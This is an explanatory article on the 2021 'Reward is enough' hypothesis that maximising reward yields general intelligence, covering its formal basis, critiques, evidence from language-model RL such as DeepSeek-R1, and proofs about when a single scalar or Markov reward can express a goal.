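# "Reward is enough": the hypothesis that maximising reward yields general intelligence

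## Sutton's view of intelligence and what the 2021 paper claims

According to the reward-is-enough hypothesis, perception, memory, language and the other abilities people call intelligent all exist to serve a single aim, which is to gain as much reward as possible in a complicated world. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, then all at the AI company DeepMind, proposed it in *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They also conjectured that machines could reach general intelligence by learning through trial and error to maximise reward.

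"Reward" is a technical term from reinforcement learning (RL), the study of how a system can learn from experience which actions bring the most reward over time. Sutton is one of the field's founders. In March 2025, he and his long-time collaborator Andrew Barto won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on RL (Amii, *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner*, 2025). The 2021 paper rests on a view of intelligence that he had held for decades.

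### The reinforcement learning problem

RL researchers divide the world into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else, including the agent's own body. In Silver and his co-authors' squirrel example, the agent is only the squirrel's brain, and its legs and teeth are part of the environment, along with the trees around it.

The agent and the environment interact step by step. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $O_t$ (what the squirrel sees, smells and feels) and picks an action $A_t$ (a command to the muscles). The environment then produces the next observation. The agent may use its whole history, $H_t = O_1, A_1, \dots, O_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t$, so Silver and colleagues write the agent as a function $A_t = \alpha(H_t)$ and the environment as $O_{t+1} = \varepsilon(H_t, A_t, \eta_t)$, where $\eta_t$ stands for chance. An agent's policy is the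 rule by which it chooses actions from its experience. The agent has limited memory and must act in real time, because the environment keeps changing while it decides. For example, a lion keeps approaching while the agent works out whether to run.

Among the things the agent observes at each step is one special number, the reward $R_t$, which measures progress towards a goal. The squirrel's reward could be satiation, or hunger with a minus sign. The paper's other running example is a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness, as judged perhaps by a person who looks in now and then. What the agent has to maximise is the total over time, or return. In its most common form this is

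$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.39 of the same reward on the next step. A squirrel that buries a nut in autumn gives up a little satiation now for more in winter, and only an agent that gives later rewards enough weight has a reason to do that. Silver and colleagues also allow a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, or an average per step.

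When rewards are rare, an agent needs some way to judge how well it is doing between them. Sutton explained this to the psychologist Stephen Hanson in an October 2021 interview, AIhub's *What is AI?*. In chess every reward is zero until the game ends, but a good player can sense throughout whether she is winning. RL researchers call the learned version of that sense a value function, which predicts the reward still to come. A program such as DeepMind's Go player AlphaGo improves by adjusting its value function and its policy, which it uses to choose its next move. Sutton thinks brains do something similar. He told Hanson that dopamine corresponds to a change in predicted reward rather than to reward itself, which is why winning a grant feels good before it has made anyone's life easier.

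### From animal learning to the reward hypothesis

Sutton came to AI from animal learning theory. He told Hanson that animals obviously learn by reward and penalty, and that he was amazed to find so little like this in AI and the engineering approaches to learning. In the late 1970s he and Barto took up the ideas of Harry Klopf, a US Air Force scientist who thought that systems which maximise something differ in kind from systems which seek a balance. Sutton still contrasts a thermostat, which has instructions for driving an error to zero, with a reward maximiser, which has to find out what to do. By 1992 he was calling RL "the whole AI problem in a microcosm", a line that opens *On Tasks and Rewards*, McGill University slides from Precup's 2022 course.

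Sutton took his definition of intelligence from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for laymen that had circulated since the 1990s, McCarthy (2007) defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Intelligence in this sense comes in degrees, and animals and some machines have it too. But when asked in the same text for a solid definition that didn't depend on human intelligence, McCarthy answered "Not yet". He went on to describe intelligence as a set of mechanisms, only some of which researchers understood. Sutton kept McCarthy's emphasis on goals but dropped the mechanisms.

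In a July 2016 post, Sutton discussed what a goal is and whether a thermostat has one. According to Andy Matuschak's notes *Rich Sutton*, Sutton's answer is that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to understand the system's behaviour in terms of a goal, an idea he took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

Sutton had proposed a more technical answer in 2004, now known as the reward hypothesis. He holds that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as an attempt to maximise the expected value of the sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives at each step. For example, a designer who wants a robot to leave a maze quickly can give it a reward of −1 for every step it spends inside. The robot then does best by getting out as fast as it can.

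Sutton holds that people have one goal and many strategies, although they seem to have many goals at once. Someone who wants both an expensive car and a nice place to live but can't afford both has to choose, and Sutton thinks her choice shows that she could weigh the two on a common scale all along. He admitted to Hanson that he took many years to get comfortable with the idea, and he called the single number his "null hypothesis", which he would hold on to for as long as he could. He also doesn't equate reward with pleasure. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, which reports on a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, gives the example of an athlete who trains through pain for a later achievement.

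McCarthy's definition and the reward hypothesis are each fairly mild, but together they imply that solving RL would solve AI, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Under the definition, intelligence is the computational part of achieving goals, and under the hypothesis, every goal amounts to maximising expected total reward, which is exactly the RL problem. The paper adds in a footnote that RL may be necessary as well as sufficient, since a system that could achieve every goal would have to maximise reward at least implicitly.

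That argument depends heavily on the word "solved", because an agent that solves RL can maximise any reward in any environment and is therefore general from the start. Silver and colleagues attempt something harder when they try to derive generality from one reward in one rich environment.

In his best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looks back over 70 years of AI and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build in what they know about the subject, which helps for a while. Then progress stalls, and a general method that can use far more computation overtakes theirs. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding an understanding of chess. Sutton advises researchers to "build in only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary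 complexity", by which he means search and learning.

Sutton's argument in the essay does not depend on reward. The speech recognisers he praises succeeded through statistics and computation. But the essay does explain the outlook of the 2021 paper, which extends Sutton's distrust of hand-built parts to the way researchers pose the problem.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Silver and colleagues' main claim, the reward-is-enough hypothesis, is that one can understand an agent's intelligence, and each of the abilities that make it up, as a means of maximising its reward. In a footnote, they distinguish it from the older reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can represent all goals, while theirs is about "the abilities that arise implicitly from the pursuit of any one such goal".

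Testing the reward hypothesis means asking whether a number can represent the kitchen robot's goal, "keep the kitchen clean", and every other goal anyone might have. The reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns what the robot would need to maximise that number once someone has chosen it. The robot would have to tell clean plates from dirty ones, handle them without breaking them, and remember where they go. It would do better still if it could follow the family's conversation and foresee the next mess, or coax the children into making less of one. Maximising the reward would therefore call for perception, motor control, memory, language and social intelligence, even though nobody specified any of them. The robot would still need these abilities if some other goal turned out to be impossible to express as a number.

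"Reward is enough" claims that the abilities associated with intelligence emerge in the pursuit of any of a great many ordinary rewards, even when those rewards aren't designed to produce them. It describes this as a "much stronger" claim than saying that a designer can in principle get any behaviour by rewarding precisely that behaviour, such as by giving a point for each grammatical sentence.

Neither hypothesis includes a method, and the paper's "good" reward-maximising agent might run on algorithms that nobody has discovered. "Reward is enough" adds a third idea, the learning conjecture, which is that powerful RL agents would in practice develop sophisticated intelligence if they learned in complex enough surroundings. If this is right, the paper says, it offers a complete pathway to artificial general intelligence. The paper gives no guarantee about how much experience such an agent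 would need, and it concedes that one can construct environments in which learning fails. One could therefore accept its account of what intelligence is for and still doubt that trial and error will produce intelligence with a practical amount of experience.

### One aim in place of many

Researchers have mostly defined a separate problem for each ability. For perception, the problem was to recognise and outline objects in images. For language, it was to parse sentences or label parts of speech. For social intelligence, it was to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Silver and colleagues see two main faults in this approach.

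One problem with training a system for a single ability is that it leaves out why the ability exists. A programmer can train a classifier to tell crocodiles from logs without considering why the distinction matters. An animal that maximises reward needs the distinction to avoid being eaten, and that reason shapes the ability. A mistake about a crocodile is more dangerous in the water than on land, and turning the head for a second look takes time and energy, but a test set of labelled pictures doesn't include this information.

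The other fault is that solving problems separately produces solutions that are hard to combine. In computer Go, researchers had used different tools for openings, shape, tactics and endgames, and had great trouble making them work together. When a single agent develops all its abilities to maximise total reward, those abilities are already integrated.

The paper goes through seven topics in this way: knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation, imitation, and general intelligence. It leaves others, including memory, imagination, common sense, creativity and emotion, as an exercise for the reader.

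Language is the most instructive case because by 2021 it already had a successful single objective other than reward, which was to predict the text in a huge corpus. "Reward is enough" grants that this objective had advanced many problems that researchers used to study separately, from grammar to summarising, but argues that it may not be sufficient by itself. What two people say while carrying an awkward piece of furniture makes sense only with the furniture in view. Speakers also choose words for their consequences, as when a salesperson adapts her language to sell or a politician to win votes. The language people need depends on who they are, so a miner needs words about the stability of rock and a farmer needs words about soil. Some situations, such as an unfamiliar disease or a rival's fresh grievance, are new, so no existing corpus contains the right thing to say.

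"Reward is enough" treats language as one more kind of behaviour. Uttering a sentence is a sequence of actions, and hearing one is a sequence of observations. An agent that understands a shout of "danger" avoids harm, and one that can say "fetch" to a dog gets the stick without walking. With more skill, an agent can follow directions to food, give instructions for growing it, bargain for it, and keep up the friendships that make later bargains easier. Better language brings more reward at each stage, so the paper concludes that language "in its full richness" arises from the pursuit of reward. This argument describes an incentive for language, and it assumes that the environment already contains other speakers, or at least animals that respond to speech.

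"Reward is enough" acknowledges that its idea has precedents. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner explained language by reinforcement in the 1950s. Hanson raised a classic difficulty with this view, asking Sutton where the reward is when a child says "we go to the store", the mother corrects it to "went", and the child cheerfully says "go" again. Sutton answered that RL is not behaviourism, because its researchers study what happens inside the mind and not just stimuli and responses. That is a fair reply to the charge of behaviourism, but he did not address the child's case.

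Sutton has not moderated his view of prediction. In a September 2025 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that a language model has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say, whereas in reinforcement learning the right thing is the one that gets reward. His description fits a model that has only learned to predict text, but by then developers were also training their chatbots on rewards.

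### What the authors later made of the title

Hanson complained that the paper contained little about the internal models an intelligent creature must have of its world. Sutton replied that it could not have contained more, because it was about the problem. He said, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." He argued that an agent needs a model in order to get reward, so specifying a reward is enough to drive the creation of the model. He compared this to the vision scientist David Marr's levels of explanation, which separate what a system computes and why (the top level) from the algorithm it uses and the hardware it runs on. Sutton places RL at the top level, which he thinks AI researchers have strangely neglected while arguing over neural networks and symbolic rules.

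This reading makes the title much easier to defend. It fits the reward-is-enough hypothesis well but the learning conjecture less well, because there "Reward is enough" turns from the problem to how one might build the agent, and suggests that reward maximisation answers that question too.

*Reward is Enough*, a set of slides for a winter 2025 RL course at McGill University, calls the paper a thought experiment and carries the subtitle "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough". The course page lists Precup and Isabeau Prémont-Schwarz as the instructors. The subtitle adds the idea of interaction, meaning that the agent has to act on its world and experience the results, which a system that learns from a fixed body of data does not do. It also replaces "reward" with "goals", and a person can believe in goals without believing that a single number captures them.

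## Does maximising reward in a rich environment produce intelligence?

The case for getting general intelligence out of reward has four steps:

1. In a rich environment, an agent needs many different abilities to get a lot of reward.
2. So behaviour that maximises reward must show those abilities.
3. Agents can find such behaviour by trial and error.
4. So RL agents in rich environments could become generally intelligent.

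The reward-is-enough hypothesis needs only the first two steps, while the learning conjecture needs all four.

To show how simple the reward can be, Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 whenever it collects a round pebble. At first it only has to recognise round pebbles and pick them up. It can collect more if it learns to find pebble beaches and understands how waves and tides move the pebbles. It could also use vehicles to carry bigger loads, quarry stone to make new pebbles, and persuade people to help. It might end up running a pebble-collecting corporation, even though the reward doesn't specify any knowledge of geology or management. They conclude that the choice of reward may matter much less than researchers tend to think, because in a complex environment even a simple reward can demand many abilities.

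The argument depends equally on the agent maximising reward and on the environment being rich. An agent can collect a decent number of pebbles by sifting one beach all day, which requires hardly any of these abilities. In a sealed room with a bin of mixed stones, even the best possible pebble collector would be little more than a sorting machine. So the argument works only where extra ability keeps increasing reward, and one has to check that for each ability.

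Alexander (2021), in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, considers the ability to design RL agents, which "Reward is enough" doesn't discuss. People can do this, so a machine with general intelligence should be able to as well. Alexander asks whether any environment would give an agent a reason to do it. The pebble world might, since a fleet of robots that learn could collect more pebbles than a single agent, but the ability would be useless in the sealed room.

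### Is the argument circular?

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat thinks the argument explains nothing. In *Building artificial intelligence*, an essay for the technology site TechTalks, he points out that Silver and his co-authors define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then offer the maximisation of reward as the explanation of intelligence. Roitblat compares them to the character in Molière who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. A forum commenter made a similar complaint by parody, writing that if "the laws of physics" replaced "the maximisation of reward" throughout the paper, its arguments would support a "physics-is-enough" hypothesis equally well.

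Sutton nearly conceded the point when he told AIhub that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". This is consistent with his view that reward specifies the problem of intelligence and leaves the solution open, since a definition can specify a problem. But if the hypothesis is also meant as a claim about the world, its content has to come from something other than the definition.

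The hypothesis gets its content from its claim about single, ordinary rewards. An agent that can maximise any reward in any environment may be intelligent by definition, but it isn't true by definition that collecting pebbles on Earth takes language. One can imagine a world where an agent with a few reflexes would collect as many pebbles as any mind could. The equivalent claim about physics has no such content, because the laws of physics apply equally to a squirrel and a nut. The claim about reward implies that agents will develop abilities where those abilities increase reward, and gives no reason to expect them elsewhere.

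Roitblat raises another objection, taken from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, that applies even to this version. The spandrels of St Mark's in Venice are the roughly triangular surfaces where its arches meet. They are an unavoidable by-product of the arches, though their decoration is so fine that a visitor might think the architect planned the building around them. Some mental abilities may likewise be by-products of others and earn no reward of their own. Much of the 2021 paper consists of plausible stories about what each ability is for, and such stories can't rule this out. The objection also matters for AI, because a by-product of how brains are built might never appear in a machine built differently.

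The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes quoted a Reddit summary of Roitblat's essay and was unimpressed. He wrote that he had seen many such arguments over the years, and that neural networks had always eventually done what the critics called conceptually impossible. His reply addresses whether machines can learn these things, but not the charge of circularity.

### Can trial and error find the behaviour?

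Even if the best behaviour would show every ability, an agent still has to find it, and "Reward is enough" (2021) does not guarantee how quickly it will. Silver and his co-authors say the speed will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the agent's inductive biases (its built-in preferences for some solutions over others).

Roitblat argues that reward can only select among actions that are already available. A mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly and find its way by sonar, however useful that would be. Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes supply the variety that selection acts on in evolution, and he says programmers supply it in AI.

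This is too strong if taken literally. A typist with only about a hundred keys could produce any book by selecting among sequences of keystrokes. The difficulty is how long the selection takes. Suppose an agent has 10 possible actions at each step and gets a reward only for one exact sequence of 20 actions. If it acted at random, it would need about $10^{20}$ attempts on average to get any reward, and it would have nothing to learn from until then. RL therefore works in practice only when something makes good attempts much more likely than one in $10^{20}$.

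The best evidence in 2021 that trial and error could succeed was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. In Go, its reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this reward, it discovered new openings and surprising shapes, and learned to play safe when ahead. In chess, the same algorithm learned about king safety and the mobility of pieces. Silver and colleagues also point to agents that learned to play Atari video games, and to robots that learned to separate objects and adjust their grip when rewarded only for successful grasps. They admit that these environments are all far narrower than the natural world.

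Roitblat replies that AlphaZero's designers did much of the work by giving it the rules, a method for searching ahead through possible moves, and a network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move. AlphaZero never had to learn that it was playing a game, or that Go stones can't be stacked. He sees no evidence that it could learn even Monopoly.

Playing against itself probably helped AlphaZero the most. A beginner who plays an equally bad beginner still wins some games, so AlphaZero had both wins and losses from the start, and its opponent improved exactly as fast as it did. The pebble collector has no such opponent. AlphaZero shows that one simple reward can produce many abilities that nobody specified, but its reward was unusually easy to find.

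### How much of the brain learns from reward?

The paper's other main source of examples is animals, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks it is mostly wrong about them. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), he argues that much of the brain doesn't learn from the main reward signal, and that there are good reasons for this.

One of Byrnes's examples is a young bird learning to sing. The obvious reward is one that rises with the quality of the song. But the bird also has to decide how much time to spend practising instead of looking for food, and the worse it sings, the more it needs to practise. That reward would therefore discourage practice in the birds that need it most. According to Byrnes, the bird's brain evolved to solve this by sending one signal to the part that controls the notes and a different one to the part that decides whether to practise.

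Byrnes also imagines a camper called Ned, who wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. If Ned's brain adjusted all its connections to make such a nasty experience less likely, he might sensibly learn not to camp there, but he might also learn to keep his eyes shut when he hears scuttling, or stop recognising spiders. To avoid this, perception has to learn from something other than reward. Byrnes thinks that low-level sensory processing learns purely by prediction, and that the brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the reward, seem to do almost no learning.

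He then asks what "Reward is enough" means by maximising reward. If it means evolution maximising reproductive success, then reward is obviously enough, since evolution produced us. If it means an animal learning from one reward signal during its life, he thinks the paper's claims about biology are mostly false. "Reward is enough" does briefly separate the two, suggesting that evolution may explain a baby's brain and that learning by trial and error may explain how it becomes an adult's. It also grants that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn. But the paper seldom says which process it means in its main examples, and evolution has already shaped the brain of the squirrel it describes.

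"Reward is enough" answers the worry that a single number carries too little information to learn from by letting an agent use other signals, as long as they help it get reward in the end. The agent can learn to predict what it will observe and use those predictions to plan. Its value function gives it something to learn from between rewards. It can also learn by watching others, as when a baby copies its mother's choice of food without copying the movements of her muscles.

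That answers a good deal of Byrnes's case, and he anticipated it. He writes that he has no objection if a system with several separately trained parts still counts as RL, but that neither the paper nor its title gave him that impression. The remaining disagreement is about where the other parts come from. Reward is enough in a strong sense if an agent that learns only from reward would develop an accurate predictor by itself, but if designers have to build the predictor and shield it from the reward, then reward specifies the agent's purpose but explains little about how it learns. Developers of language models have since built the predictor first and trained with reward afterwards.

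### Prediction first, then reward

In 2021 Silver and his co-authors gave three reasons why learning from existing data would fall short:

- Prediction helps an agent understand its experience but doesn't tell it which action to choose.
- An agent that imitates people may be limited to what people already do.
- A fixed collection of data is enough only for problems that the data already largely solve. A huge record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester.

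Language models provide a way to test these reasons. Developers first train a model to predict text, which gives them a "base model", and then adjust it, often with RL. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an unusually clean experiment. Researchers at the Chinese company started from a base model trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mainly from web pages and e-books. Developers would normally show the model examples of good answers next, but the researchers skipped this step and used RL on problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. They rewarded correct answers and a required format, in which the model wrote out its reasoning before its answer, but they did not reward any particular way of reasoning.

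For each question the model wrote 16 answers. The algorithm scored each answer against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the 16 rewards vary. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the right ones more likely in future. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about how to solve that problem, which illustrates Roitblat's point about selection.

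Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers combined several attempts by majority vote. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, built on the same base, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer as it began checking its work and trying alternatives. The researchers had skipped the human examples because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model, and the result supports the doubts about imitation raised in the 2021 paper.

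The gains were uneven, however. R1-Zero scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, down from the base model's 58.6%. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same answer. This is roughly what the reward-is-enough hypothesis would predict, because mathematics and programming problems require reasoning and very little else. To make a model that people would want to use, the DeepSeek team added examples of conversational reasoning and further rewards, including one for keeping to a single language.

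The team also attributes the good answers to pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text. The training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and RL could pick out the best of them.

### Does reward add new abilities?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. They compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) before and after RL. They counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeded, with $k$ as high as 1,024 on some tests.

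The RL versions scored much higher than the starting models when each had a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, RL raised the single-attempt score on unseen competition problems from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered the score over 256 attempts from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its RL version solved 19, all of which were among those 23. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind rare successes and found at least one sound solution for most of the problems.

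They conclude that RL made the models better at finding solutions already within their reach, but less able to find some of the rarer ones. Training a model on reasoning written by a stronger model did extend the range of problems it could solve. The new abilities here therefore came from imitation rather than reward, almost the reverse of what the 2021 paper would lead one to expect. But the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, a more polished relative of R1-Zero, had itself learned partly by RL.

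Yue and colleagues acknowledge, however, that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so whether an ability counts as "already there" is partly a matter of degree. A solution that turns up once in 256 tries is also of little use to someone who can't tell which try is right. The models were small by the standards of the leading laboratories, and the researchers left open whether much longer RL training would eventually surpass the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, by contrast, that RL can push a model beyond its base if it follows a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems. The arithmetic above suggests that this might work, because a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves and a good curriculum can keep supplying them.

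Prediction alone can also produce new abilities. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, language models can develop reasoning abilities at a large enough scale, although pretraining them to that point typically takes a lot of computation. So the abilities that RL builds on can grow without reward.

### Why language models don't settle the question

R1-Zero is a poor test of the learning conjecture. It could already use two languages and do a great deal of mathematics before it received its first reward, and in each episode it only answered one question and received a reward. If a model like this became generally intelligent, that might be mostly because of its earlier training in predicting text. If it stopped improving, a defender of the conjecture could argue that its environment was too simple.

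Yue and colleagues explain why RL on language models nearly always starts from a base model. Programs that learn Go or Atari games often start from nothing and can keep improving with no obvious ceiling. There are so many more possible texts that a language model starting from nothing would almost never produce one that earned a reward. Pretraining solves this problem but also keeps the model close to what it has already learned, because most texts that differ greatly from that are nonsense and earn nothing.

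A defender could still argue that pretraining fits the conjecture, because the 2021 paper allows for innate knowledge and for learning by watching others, and the internet is a vast record of what people have done. But Silver and colleagues expected innate knowledge to play a limited part. They thought an agent could hold only so much of it and that useful knowledge was hard to build in, though pretraining has since proved very effective at doing so.

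Sutton himself doesn't use this defence. In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he argued that language models have no goal, and for that reason he also rejected the idea that they give an agent useful prior knowledge to build on. That view is hard to reconcile with R1-Zero, which made its large gains by building on a language model.

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton favour agents that learn mainly from their own experience. Silver has since started a company, reportedly called Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to build systems that learn without human data. If it puts such an agent in a world much richer than a board game, it would test the conjecture far more directly. The agent would have to find its first rewards without help from human text.

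## Can a single number express every goal?

Both the squirrel and the pebble collector receive their reward as a single number, which RL researchers call a scalar reward. In 2022 the computer scientist Peter Vamplew and eleven co-authors replied to the 2021 paper with *Scalar reward is not enough*. They don't dispute explaining intelligence by reward, but they want agents to receive a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective. For example, a self-driving car might get separate scores for travel time, comfort, safety and fuel.

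In their reply to the 2021 paper, Vamplew and his co-authors agree that an agent maximising a single number could gain knowledge, learn, imitate and come to use language. They doubt that its language would be as complex as ours, because people use language to pursue aims that can conflict, such as persuading a colleague and keeping her trust. They find similar conflicts in social life and in perception, where a longer look gives better information but takes more time.

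A single number can depend on several things at once, so conflicts like these don't rule it out. To rule it out, Vamplew and his co-authors need an example of a goal that no single number can express.

### What an agent gains from a list

Silver and colleagues treat problems with several objectives as special cases of maximising one reward. Vamplew and colleagues think the single reward is the special case. A single number is a list of length one, so an agent that can handle any list of rewards can also handle a single reward. Adding a list into one number loses information, since a total of 8 might come from 8 and 0 or from 4 and 4. They are right about the mathematics, but it doesn't follow that intelligence needs the more general kind of reward.

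They also argue that an agent adapts faster if it learns from a list of separate scores instead of one blended score. If the price of fuel rises sharply, engineers have to change the blend and retrain a car that learned from one score. A car that learned from separate scores can work out good policies for many blends in advance and switch to a suitable one at once.

Vamplew and his co-authors base an oversight method on this, called review-and-adjust. The agent learns a set of policies, each best under a different weighting of the objectives. It carries out one, perhaps chosen with a user's help, and an overseer reviews the results and the agent's explanation of the trade-off it made. The overseer can then pick another policy without retraining the agent, or add an objective that nobody had thought of. Vamplew and his co-authors also want the agent to hand a decision back to people when it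 can't tell which trade-off they would want. Their example is a parrot loose in an automated factory, whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production.

This would be useful to engineers, but it is weaker as an objection to the hypothesis. A car rewarded only with profit could observe the price of fuel and learn to drive gently when fuel was expensive, as long as the price had varied during its training. Vamplew and his co-authors grant that practical considerations don't count against a theoretical hypothesis. An agent with a list still has to choose one action, so it needs some rule for comparing lists.

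### Where weighted sums fail

The simplest rule is a weighted sum, and the 2021 paper gives weighted combinations of objectives as an example of what a single number can represent. Vamplew and his co-authors reply that weighted sums can never select some of the available compromises. Suppose a delivery robot has three policies, with these total scores for each run:

| Policy | Safety | Speed | Worse of the two |
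|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fast | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If safety has weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and speed has weight $1-w$, the cautious policy scores $10w$, the fast one $10(1-w)$, and the balanced one 4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so the cautious or the fast policy always scores at least 5. The balanced policy therefore never scores highest, whatever the weights.

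Whether this matters depends on what the robot's owner wants. If she cares about averages over many runs, the robot can toss a coin between the two extremes and average 5 on both scores, which beats the balanced policy. But if she cares about the worse score on each run, the coin toss gives her 0 every time and the balanced policy gives her 4. No weighted sum expresses that goal, but a single number can if she rewards the robot with the worse of its two scores at the end of each run.

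Her goal is harder to express with a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Suppose the robot can earn either a safety point or a speed point at each step. The value of a speed point depends on which total is lower, so the reward has to depend on the running totals.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a single-number Markov reward can rank all policies in the same order as a goal with several objectives only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum. This assumes that nobody adds information such as running totals. Matching the whole ranking is a demanding standard. If a designer only wants one particular policy to come out best, some Markov reward will always achieve this, provided that the policy depends only on the current state and never acts at random. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because agents in complex environments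 seldom find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the mediocre ones correctly.

### The conditions for a single number

Sutton's reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, covers far more than weighted sums. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when it holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. Because an agent can rarely be sure what will happen, the preferences also cover lotteries, which give different histories with different probabilities. Four of their conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

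- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

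Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meeting all four conditions match the expected value of some number $u$, called utility. Bowling and colleagues point out that this already gives a single-number reward. At each step, the designer sets the reward to the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far. The robot's owner could reward each rise in the worse score. In general, though, such a reward may require a complete memory of the past.

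A Markov reward needs a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose an agent prefers one future to another, and we put the same step $t$ in front of both. The condition allows this to weaken the preference by a factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, but not to reverse it. If a goal meets all five conditions, and only then, there is a Markov reward $r$ such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

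Here $t \cdot h$ is the history that starts with step $t$ and continues with $h$. Its utility is the reward for the first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. When $\gamma(t)$ is the same at every step, applying the formula repeatedly gives the ordinary discounted return.

So if a goal breaks only the condition about time, a single number can still express it with the help of memory. If it breaks any of the other four conditions, a single number can't fit all its preferences, even with unlimited memory.

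### Goals that need memory

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. The colleagues included Precup and Singh, two of the four researchers who wrote "Reward is enough". In one of the paper's examples, which has two states and two actions, a policy is acceptable only if it takes different actions in the two states.

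A commuter can take the coast road or the hill road in either direction, and wants to come home by a different road from the one she took to work. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable round trips best must make the two roads equally good choices from home and equally good choices from work. Taking the coast road both ways is then just as good, although the task forbids it.

The commuter's goal breaks the condition about time, because her preference between the roads home depends on how she went out. In *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022) solved the problem in the two-state example by adding information to the state. If the commuter's state includes the road she took that morning, a reward of 1 for returning by the other road expresses her goal.

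Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward in any finite, fully known environment, or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in environments with only a few states. In nearly all their settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment an agent will end up in may therefore be unable to write its reward in advance.

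Vamplew and his co-authors also argue that one signal could not combine pain, which calls for an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours or days. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) supports a narrower conclusion, that the combined reward must depend on the past as well as the current state and action. Suppose an agent discounts pain by a factor of 0.5 per step and hunger by 0.9. Ten steps ahead, the weight of hunger relative to pain has grown by a factor of $(0.9/0.5)^{10}$, or about 357. For the agent to stick to its original plan, the reward has to depend on how much time has passed, but it can still be one number.

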